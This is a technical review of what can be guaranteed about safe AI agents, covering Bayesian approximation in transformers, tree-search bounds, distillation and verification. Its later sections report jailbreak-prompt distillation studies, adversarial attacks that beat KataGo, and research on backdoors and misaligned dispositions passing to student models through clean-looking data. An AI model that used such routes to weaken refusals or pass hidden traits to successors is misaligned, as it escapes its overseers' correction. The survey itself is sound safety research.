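Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to make neural networks Bayesian by maintaining a distribution over the network's weights. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) reviews the difficulties. A common simplification treats the weights as independent of one another, which looks severe but may do little harm in a deep network. How severe an approximation is can depend on the setting, so Farquhar recommends judging it by the decisions it supports, but concedes that this will never provide a guarantee.

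More recent work tests whether an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind language models, behaves as if it were updating a posterior over possible tasks while it reads its input. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) restates a theoretical result that gives reason to expect this, which is that the predictor with the lowest possible average training loss is the exact Bayesian one. The result assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, so the paper also measures how close small transformers come to the exact Bayesian predictor on tasks with a known posterior.

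In one task, a random rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different output, and the network has to predict the next output from the pairs it has seen. The correct prediction gives each unused output equal probability. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average, and it could not have memorized the rules because there are about 2.4 × 10^18 of them.

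In another task, the network had to track a hidden state that changes at random. Agarwal and colleagues trained it on sequences with 20 predictions and tested it on longer ones. They also trained a version whose top two layers had no attention, the mechanism that retrieves information from earlier in the input.

| Predictions per sequence | Average error, full transformer | Average error, no attention in top two layers |
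|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 bits | 0.0016 bits |
| 30 | 0.0125 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 50 | 0.029 bits | 1.79 bits |

Both versions look almost perfectly Bayesian at the training length, and only the longer sequences show that one of them has not learned a reliable method of updating.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes similar experiments by Reuter and colleagues, who compared transformers with slow, accurate sampling methods on several statistical models. The transformers often came close to the full Bayesian answer, even on some data unlike their training data.

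In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) found a sharper limit. A network received pairs of numbers from 0 to 15 and had to infer whether the rule behind them was a rotation, which adds a fixed number and wraps around at 16, or an arbitrary pairing. An exact Bayesian who initially gives a rotation a 50% probability raises it to 99.5% after three pairs that fit one. Transformers learned this inference well when each symbol always stood for the same number, with errors as low as 0.005 bits in a larger model.

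The networks failed when each sequence relabelled the symbols at random and supplied a key. Their error was 1.28 bits with 2.8 million parameters and 1.17 bits with 316 million. The relabelling would not affect an exact Bayesian. Another network learned to read the key perfectly, but training did not teach networks to combine that skill with arithmetic. Dalal and colleagues also tested leading language models and found roughly Bayesian behaviour, with errors about 55 times those of a network trained for the task. They treat that figure as a rough indication because they could see only part of each model's predictions.

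*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct negative evidence. It studies transformers trained on many bandit problems to choose the best arm, given a record of earlier choices and rewards. With unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive network, this training produces Thompson sampling.

They tested two properties that any such sampler should have. In these bandits, the posterior depends only on summary statistics, such as how often the agent has chosen each arm and the total reward from it, so reordering the record should not change the next choice. Beliefs should also not drift predictably. If an agent now has a 30% chance of choosing an arm, that chance should still average 30% after the agent simulates its own future observations.

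Every network failed every test of the first property. Two modified versions also predicted rewards, so the second test could be run on them. One failed it every time, and the other passed only twice. Yet in one type of bandit, this second version's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. Designing the network to ignore order fixed the reordering failure but not the others. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other language models of that period failed a test for predictable drift.

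These results are compatible with the positive ones because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues ran each test on 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small discrepancies. A failed test shows that a network is not exactly Bayesian, but not how far off it is. Agarwal and colleagues measured the average error, which can be tiny without being zero.

A network can have a tiny average error and still fail to account for a rare danger. In the hidden-state task, the average KL divergence from the exact prediction was about 0.0001 nats. Being wrong by 10 nats on every prediction in one task out of 2^20 would add only about 0.00001 nats to that average. A network can sometimes handle cases with very low prior weight, as in the pairing task, where each rule has a weight of about 4 × 10^−19. The network handles rules it has never seen because one procedure works for all of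 them, but a rare catastrophe may share no such procedure with the training tasks. Only if designers can simulate the catastrophe can they include more examples of it in training and correct the weights afterwards.

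## What can search with limited computing time guarantee?

Even with a perfect model of the world, a real planner can examine only some of the possible plans. Theorists often give the planner a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state, drawn with the right probabilities. They ask how many times the planner must call the simulator to find a good action.

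### Sparse sampling

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) gives a planner whose computing time per decision does not depend on the number of states. The planner draws C random outcomes for each of the k actions in the current state, then does the same from every resulting state, down to a depth of H steps. Then it works backward. An action's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of its C outcomes, and a state's value is the value of its best action. C and H depend on how accurate the answer has to be.

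With k actions, C sampled outcomes per action and a horizon of H steps, the planner makes about (kC)^H calls, which is exponential in the horizon. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 10% of the maximum value, the theorem's formulas give a depth of 79 steps and 55 billion outcomes per action, or about 10^872 calls. Sampling less at greater depths reduces this to its square root, 10^436. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) describes a later planner that adapts its sampling to the results so far. The number of operations this planner needs has the same form, so with two actions, 100 samples per state and a depth of 10, it needs about 10^23.

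A better algorithm can't avoid the exponential computing time. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree that has a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. As in Kosoy's password game, the planner gets no clues and can only try leaves until it finds the reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward 229 steps away counts a tenth as much as an immediate one, and a tree of that depth has about 10^69 leaves.

Checking that one plan is safe can take much less computing time than finding the best plan. If the simulator is accurate and nothing is random, a single run shows whether a fixed plan ends in ruin. If outcomes are random, 4,603 runs without a ruin show with 99% confidence that the chance of ruin is below one in 1,000. These runs have to be made after the planner has chosen the plan, because a search favours plans whose earlier runs were lucky.

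### The UCT rule

Most practical planners decide as they go which branches deserve more simulations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The best-known version is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), built from a rule for bandit problems. It repeats three steps until time runs out:

1. Starting from the current state, follow the action with the highest score at each state already in the tree.
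2. On reaching a state outside the tree, add it and estimate its value, for example by playing on at random.
3. Update the average total reward of every action along the path.

The planner then takes the action with the highest average. The score of action a during the search is

$$\bar X_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_a}}$$

where X̄ₐ is the average total reward after taking a, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, N is the number of visits to the state, and nₐ is the number of times the search has tried a there. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials. Suppose that in 100 visits the search has tried a 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and b 10 times, with an average of 0.4. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.36, so the next simulation tries b.

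Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem is that the probability of choosing the wrong action goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. In their experiments on random games with two moves per turn, the number of simulations needed to find the right move grew only roughly as 2^(D/2) with the depth D, which is the square root of the number of leaves. But the theorem doesn't bound how many simulations are needed to make a wrong choice unlikely, and results from random games provide little evidence about the worst case.

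### The D-chain

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a small problem on which UCT takes an extremely long time to find the best path. At each of D steps, the agent can either continue or leave. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of 1−1/D, leaving at the second gives 1−2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. The rewards found along the best path therefore keep falling until the search reaches the end.

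Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof. The easiest case to follow is a variant called polynomial UCT, whose bonus is N^(1/4)/√nₐ. Consider the first simulation that reaches the end of the chain. At every step, continuing must have scored at least as well as leaving. Its average reward was lower by at least 1/D, because the search had not yet seen the final reward, so its bonus must have been at least 1/D. If m_d is the number of simulations that have passed through the state after d steps, this requires

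$$m_{d-1}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{m_d}{D^2}\right)^2$$

Each state therefore needs roughly the square of the number of visits that the next one needs, apart from the division by D². Near the end of the chain the division dominates, and the number of visits at least doubles with each step back toward the start. Once it is large enough, the repeated squaring takes over, and the total number of simulations is at least

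$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-2-4\log_2 D\rfloor}}$$

At depth 32, the formula gives 2^1024, or about 10^308, while exhaustive search would examine 2^32 leaves, about four billion. The paper's example gives 2^1024 for depth 25, but the formula gives 2^16 at that depth. The formula's value first exceeds the number of leaves examined by exhaustive search at depth 26.

Standard UCT is worse, because its logarithmic bonus grows more slowly. At depth 16, the bound is e^32, or about 79 trillion simulations for a tree with 65,536 leaves. At depth 18, it is e^(6.7 trillion).

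A search that fails on the 32-step chain can still leave at the first step and get 31/32 of the best reward. If the reward for every exit is halved, leaving at the first step loses just over half of the available reward, and by the same argument polynomial UCT still needs at least 2^64 simulations.

The proof assumes that ties are broken in favor of the exit and that the search keeps revisiting exits whose reward it has already found. The bound would not apply to a program that marked finished branches as solved, so Orseau and Munos suggest replacing each exit with an endless subtree.

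The paper also adapts the proof to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero's bonus is proportional to √N/(nₐ+1) and to the probability that a trained network gives the action. If the network gives both actions a probability of 1/2 everywhere and the bonus constant is 4, the bound is 2^256 at depth 20 (the paper prints 2^2048) and 2^524,288 at depth 32. The proof does not cover a network that favours continuing, which successful training should produce, and in that case the guarantee depends on the network.

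Coquelin and Munos propose safer rules, which explore much more. One increases the bonus exponentially with the number of levels below a state. Its regret bound holds for every tree, but at depth 20 it guarantees nothing for the first 10^18 simulations. Another rule treats each leaf as a separate arm of a bandit. If the best leaf in a tree of depth 20, with a million leaves, is at least 0.1 better than every other, this rule's total regret stays below about nine billion with 95% confidence, however long it runs.

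### Repairing the convergence proof

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the proof of the theorem about UCT in the limit treats the rewards reaching a state as more independent than they are. Those rewards come from choices lower in the tree, which change as the search learns. The proof also needs large deviations from the expected regret to be exponentially unlikely, but earlier work had shown that this fails even in ordinary bandit problems.

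Their repair is to use a bonus proportional to N^(1/4)/√nₐ. In environments without randomness in the transitions, they prove that n simulations to depth H give an expected value estimate whose error is at most

$$\gamma^{H}\varepsilon_0+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

where ε₀ is the largest error, over all states, of the function that evaluates positions at the bottom of the tree. More simulations reduce only the second term. At γ = 0.99, a search 50 steps deep can still pass on 61% of the evaluator's worst error.

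The new bonus has the same form as the one that needs 2^1024 simulations on the D-chain. The two results are compatible because the theorem allows a large constant in front of 1/√n and a large multiplier on the bonus. The proof bounds the probability of a deviation of size z by β/z^ξ, and the exponent ξ shrinks by more than a factor of four with each level up the tree. A ten-level search therefore needs an exponent of about 2.4 million at the bottom. If Hoeffding's inequality, the usual bound for averages of independent rewards, supplies that exponent, the bonus there needs a multiplier of about 470. With that multiplier, a search that had visited a state a million times would still split its visits about 52 to 48 between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.

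Later work extends the theorem to more realistic environments. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) allows random transitions with fixed probabilities. To calculate how many simulations are enough, a user has to estimate the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, which is part of what the search is supposed to find. *POLY-HOOT* covers continuous spaces and converges to a small neighbourhood of the best value.

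In *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, Kong and Indelman (2026) study agents that cannot observe the state directly and instead plan with a probability distribution over states. When there are finitely many possible observations, the paper bounds the probability of any given error after n simulations. The bound's constants depend on the number of actions, the depth, the largest possible value, the gap between the best two actions and the probability of the rarest observation. The paper also handles continuous observations by grouping similar ones into cells.

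Their analysis starts from a sample of possible states rather than the exact distribution over them. The sample can miss a rare danger, as in approximate Bayesian inference, and running more simulations from the same sample will not correct that.

### Planners with a limit on risk

Ordinary tree search maximizes average reward, so it can choose a plan with a small chance of disaster if the plan's other outcomes are good enough. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) adds a constraint on conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At the 90% level, this is the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes. The paper's first planner, CVaR-MCTS, penalizes actions whose estimated CVaR exceeds a set limit. The second, W-MCTS, adds a margin for errors in the simulator, and this margin shrinks as the search visits a state more often.

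The proof of the CVaR-MCTS theorem applies Hoeffding's inequality to rewards and costs from the search tree as if they were independent draws with a fixed average, and the paper does not justify this. Shah and colleagues found fault with this kind of step in the analysis of UCT. If the theorem holds, its guarantee looks practical: with one type of cost, about 148,000 visits per state would put the true CVaR within 0.1 of the budget with 95% confidence.

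Another weakness of the W-MCTS theorem is that its bound on the probability of failure includes a term, 2exp(−2ε₀²), that does not shrink as the planner runs more simulations. Here ε₀ sets the initial size of the margin for simulator error. If ε₀ is 1, the bound never falls below 27%. A larger margin lowers the bound but makes the planner more cautious.

The experiments are better evidence than the proofs. In a simulated highway task, W-MCTS had a CVaR of cost of 0.24, compared with 0.70 for ordinary tree search, and an average reward of 0.84, compared with 0.41. The results on three other driving tasks were similar. A designer who wanted a guarantee could test the finished planner on fresh simulations, where Hoeffding's inequality does apply. If the planner searches again at every step, each test run has to include all of those searches. The guarantee would carry over to the real environment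 only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

### An AIXI that runs

The classic attempt to build an approximate AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that combines tree search with a learned model (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*). It replaces AIXI's optimal planning with a version of UCT that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. It also replaces the class of all computable environments with models that predict each bit of the next observation and reward from a limited number of recent bits. Context tree weighting calculates the exact Bayesian mixture of these models. The number of models grows doubly exponentially with context length, but the time per bit grows only linearly.

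The same agent, without being told the rules, learned to play well in several small games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker. It did less well in a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts for points after eating a power pill.

Some guarantees still hold. If one of the models is correct, the total prediction error grows only logarithmically with experience. If UCT converges, the agent's choices approach the best plan under its model and horizon. The first condition, realizability, is much harder to satisfy than for AIXI because no model in the class can represent a danger whose only warning came before the context began. The agent also took random actions at a declining rate while learning. These were harmless in games that restart after a loss, but would be dangerous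 in a world with traps.

Faster code has not changed these limits. *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) describes a new implementation that runs 1.4 to 3 times as fast as the C++ reference version and 70 to 140 times as fast as a common Python version. Its rewards were no better overall. It scored above both older programs in five of 18 comparisons, below both in six and between them in seven.

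### Adversarial attacks on Go programs

Go suits search unusually well because its rules give an exact simulator and nothing is random, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source program, at superhuman settings (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

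The opponent wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, not by playing Go well in general. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program based on KataGo.

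The error bound for tree search helps explain how this is possible. It depends on the evaluator's worst error over all positions, whereas a program's playing strength reflects its errors in the positions that usually arise. Ring-shaped groups are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo's network could evaluate them very inaccurately without making the program much weaker. An opponent trained to exploit the program can steer the game toward such positions. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most games at ten million simulations per move.

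Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against existing attacks, but none withstood the new ones. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular examples of the weakness but still had it.

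## Does a network trained to imitate a safe agent stay safe?

The safe agents in the theorems are too slow for most practical uses. A common workaround is distillation, in which engineers run the slow agent (the teacher) in many situations, record what it does, and train a fast network (the student) to do the same.

AlphaZero learned by imitating its own search. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to find better moves than the network alone would choose. AlphaZero plays games against itself, and training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network guides the next search.

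Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge, uses a similar loop. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the same answers directly. If the person consults ten copies each time, six rounds approximate a tree of about a million consultations. The safety argument is by induction. If the current model is safe, a careful person using copies of it should be safe too, and the next model is safe if distillation preserves that safety. If one distillation step fails to preserve it, the argument no longer holds for that model or any later one.

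### How imitation errors add up

Suppose the student's action differs from the teacher's with average probability ε per step, measured on the states the teacher visits. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After its first mistake, the student may be in states the teacher never visited, where its training gives no assurance about its behaviour. If it can lose at most 1 per step, its expected loss is at most T × Tε, or T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

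With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1,000, which is the most the student could lose. If mistakes are independent and the first one leads to a trap, the average loss is about 368.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which trains the student on states that it reaches itself:

1. Record some of the teacher's runs and train a first student on them.
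2. Let the current student act, and ask the teacher what it would have done in each state the student reached.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new student, and return to step 2.

Let u be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the student acts for t + 1 steps instead of t before the teacher takes over, only one decision changes, so the loss grows by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. Adding up these increases over all T steps shows that the student's total loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the student itself reaches. If the teacher can repair any mistake with a loss of 1, the bound is 1 instead of 1,000 for the same T and ε.

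But no teacher can recover from a trap, so when there are traps, u is about 1,000 and the bound is as bad as before. DAgger also needs the slow teacher's answer in every state the student reaches, and it lets a half-trained student act, which could be fatal in a world with traps.

### When the horizon penalty disappears

The factor of T² can be avoided, even without DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies students that learn only from recorded runs, using the logarithmic loss that is standard for language models. This loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the student gave to the teacher's action.

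Their proof counts mistakes per run instead of per step. If the teacher never chooses at random, the student follows the teacher's path until their first disagreement. The student's expected loss is therefore at most R, the largest possible total reward, times the chance of any disagreement during a run. With n recorded runs, training on the logarithmic loss makes that chance small enough that, with probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most

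$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies the student could have learned. With a million policies, 95% confidence and R = 1,000, about 14,000 runs bring the bound down to 10. If the only reward is 1 for a good final outcome, the same number of runs brings it down to 0.01, however long each run lasts. In a simulated walking task, Foster and colleagues found that the student's loss, as a share of the total reward, did not depend on the length of the run.

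The result requires one of the student's possible policies to match the teacher exactly, which is doubtful when the student is a small network and the teacher is a long search. The student must also use the same parameters at every step, as most networks do, because otherwise |Π| grows rapidly with T. And if the teacher chooses at random and can earn reward at every step, the number of runs needed for a given total loss can again grow as T². Several of the safe agents, including Kosoy's, choose at random.

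For a real network, |Π| is also enormous. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^(32 million) possible settings, so this version of the bound is vacuous until the teacher has completed about 177 million runs.

### From "never" to "rarely"

All these results bound an average loss, but many safety properties require that something never happen. Suppose a run scores 0 if it ends in ruin and 1 otherwise, and the teacher never causes ruin. With a million possible policies, the bound from Foster and colleagues limits the student's chance of ruin to about 140/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Getting this limit below one in a million takes about 140 million runs, and no finite number of runs brings it to zero.

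One reason a network trained to imitate a safe agent may not stay safe is that most networks' final layer usually gives every action a probability above zero, and even a tiny chance of a fatal action at each step adds up over a long run. The usual training loss hardly discourages this, since a probability of 0.001 on an action that the teacher never takes adds only about 0.001 nats. Training on the KL divergence from student to teacher instead would rule such actions out, but only if the teacher gives them a probability of exactly zero, which a teacher that is itself a network rarely does.

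If the student always takes its most probable action, it avoids these accidental choices, but it may still have learned the wrong action for a rare situation. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in ten million of the teacher's steps. A record of a million steps has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A student that always takes a fatal action in that situation would have an error rate of only one in ten million on the teacher's states.

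A safer teacher can make safety harder to learn by imitation, because it avoids the situations in which its caution would be visible. The Golden Handcuffs agent makes only finitely many safety handovers, so a recording from late in its life might contain none. A network could imitate that recording perfectly without learning when to hand over control.

### A student that asks for help

A student could instead recognize when it does not know what the teacher would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the cautious imitator that the "don't do anything I mightn't do" proposal builds on. This student asks the teacher to act when its plausible models of the teacher disagree. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the student gives no action a higher probability than the teacher does, so it never takes an action the teacher would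 never take.

The guarantee is much weaker for events that the teacher makes very unlikely but not impossible. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that the student causes such an event while the true model remains among the plausible ones. The bound goes to zero as the teacher's chance of causing the event does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.01 for the true model, a plausibility cutoff α of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is vacuous unless the teacher's chance is below about 10^(−7.3 million).

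The bound on requests for help is also loose. With the same numbers, it would allow the student to ask at every step for almost five quadrillion steps. The student asked for far less help in a small simulation, where it imitated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. The agent specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the choices do not follow the right probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the student asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or for about 4% of the restaurant requests, and no client quit.

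In distillation, the system could use the slow, safe agent to answer when the student's uncertainty is high, and skip the slow calculation otherwise. But the simulation used exact Bayesian inference over a short list of models that included the true one, which is not available for a large network.

### A student that a program can check

Another option is to accept that distillation may introduce errors and choose a student simple enough to check afterwards. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with an algorithm called VIPER, which distils a network into a decision tree. The tree selects an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of a certain point.

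VIPER collects data as DAgger does, but also uses the teacher's estimate of the reward each action will lead to. It samples each state in proportion to the gap in estimated reward between its best and worst actions, so the tree learns most from states where a mistake would lose the most reward. This makes the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with DAgger's 7,967. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for a version of the method with a convex training loss. Decision trees do not meet that condition, so the bound does not cover them, and the tree itself has to be checked.

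For each of five states, it took under three seconds to check how far the inputs could change before the decision tree playing Pong chose a different action. For a neural network, the same check with a leading verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

The most informative test was a simplified Pong in which a single paddle has to keep a ball in play. The teacher network played perfectly, and so did the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it. Bastani and colleagues then wrote the game's rules and the tree as logical formulas and used a solver to check whether the tree could ever lose. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss. The original network did not fail in this case, so distillation had introduced an error that ordinary play did not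 reveal.

Either adding one node to the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed it. After either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof shows by induction that a ball starting anywhere in the top half of the screen always comes back up safely, provided its vertical speed is not too low.

The method needs an exact description of the environment and a short list of meaningful inputs. For a pole balanced on a cart, Bastani and colleagues verified a three-node tree for only ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. A simulated running robot needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, which they did not verify. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people cannot follow trees this deep, even if a computer can. Nobody has a comparable tree for a language model.

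### Refusals in distilled language models

Language models provide a practical test, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to three smaller models. They gave o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, designed to elicit harmful answers. They then trained the smaller models on its responses and tested them on 3,150 new prompts.

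The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. Training on its responses raised the rate for Gemma-2-2B from 5.0% to 21.6%, and for Qwen3-8B from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B went from 12.5% to 13.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the increases came from the teacher's more nuanced responses, about a third of the data, which discuss a dangerous topic without becoming unsafe. The students had copied the style of these responses without learning what the teacher avoids saying. Two of the three students trained without them were safer than before distillation.

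Distillation on harmless tasks can also weaken refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained small models to match larger ones from the same families on ordinary instructions. Some runs used a chat template, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and others used plain text. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, Gemma-2-2B complied with 16% of requests before distillation, 19% after distillation with plain text, and 51% after distillation with the chat template. On another benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rose from 12% to 30% with plain text and 40% with the chat template.

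Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the template that the student sees. Their figures suggest that the combination of the student's and teacher's templates matters, since Gemma's rate was only 18% when the student used the chat template and the teacher did not. The teacher itself may matter little, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and template, with no teacher, raised Gemma's rate to 53%. The teacher rarely has reason to refuse harmless instructions, so the student sees few refusals to imitate while training changes its earlier habits.

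Despite these failures, safe behaviour can sometimes be distilled. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused harmful requests but also nearly all harmless ones, and the student learned to refuse the harmful requests without picking up the excessive refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that a student's safety depends on which teacher trains it, but larger or more capable teachers do not always produce safer students.

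### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn things from its teacher that are not visible in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher told to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators, and train a copy of the original model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

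A short calculation suggests why this can happen when the two models start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The component of this step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

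$$\Delta\cdot\eta J^{\top}J\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\;\ge\;0$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. But this does not guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. One student's rate of naming wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the system prompt, the instruction at the start of a conversation, was the same in training and testing. The rate was 13% when they left that prompt out of testing. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, so they consider it a fragile artifact. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights.

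*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found exceptions to both claims. In Pythia-160M, a small model, a preference passed to the student even when training updated all the weights. It also passed between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though usually much more weakly. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. With different starting weights and data order, 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

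*Beyond Owls* (2026) finds that capabilities and backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger, can pass to students in the same way as a harmless trait like a favourite animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) warns that a model with a harmful disposition could pass it on to its successors through data that looks clean. With iterated distillation, such a trait could spread further in every round.

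In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this with misaligned teachers. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give bad medical or sports responses, then used them to teach fresh copies of the original model on harmless prompts. A filter removed any bad answers the teachers wrote. The table gives the share of the students' test answers that were coherent but misaligned, meaning unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

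| How the student learned | Harmless prompts on many topics | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on those answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |

In the last method, as in DAgger, the student learns from the teacher's judgement of the student's own behaviour. This student never trained on text the teacher wrote, yet it became about as misaligned as the students that did. Askin and colleagues also removed misaligned answers from the student's writing before each update, but this did not reduce the final rate of misalignment.

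When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with aligned teachers, all three methods brought the students back close to the original model's level of alignment. The researchers suggest that this worked more completely than the reverse because the models had extensive safety training before they were misaligned.

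## What can certify that a trained network is close enough to its specification?

The Pong-playing tree in the previous section seemed perfect until a solver found a starting position from which it could lose. Engineers therefore need evidence about the finished network as well as confidence in how they trained it. A certificate is checkable evidence that a particular system has a stated property. Researchers use or are developing four main kinds.

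| Certificate | What it assumes | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Real use resembles the test | A failure rate above about 3/n, after n clean trials |
| Generalization bound | Real use resembles the training data, and a short code describes what the network learned | A high average error |
| Formal verification | Someone can define the inputs and the forbidden outputs mathematically | Every violation within that definition |
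| Mechanistic estimate | The estimator's guesses about how the network's parts interact are right | In principle, harm too rare to appear in any test |

### Testing

If a network's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1−p)^n. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so n trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule applies to networks of any size and requires no knowledge of how they work.

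Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion trials without a failure, or 95 years at one trial per second. To have a 90% chance of passing, the network needs a true failure rate of about one in 28 billion, which is much better than the standard being tested. If it fails a trial and engineers retrain it, the result is a new network, and the count restarts from zero.

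Weaker guarantees may not be enough for systems deployed in many copies. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that a 99.9% safety guarantee is too weak for autonomous vehicles if companies deploy millions of them. Such a guarantee would allow a thousand unsafe vehicles in every million. They add that a simulation covers only a limited time, so it cannot show that a system stays safe indefinitely.

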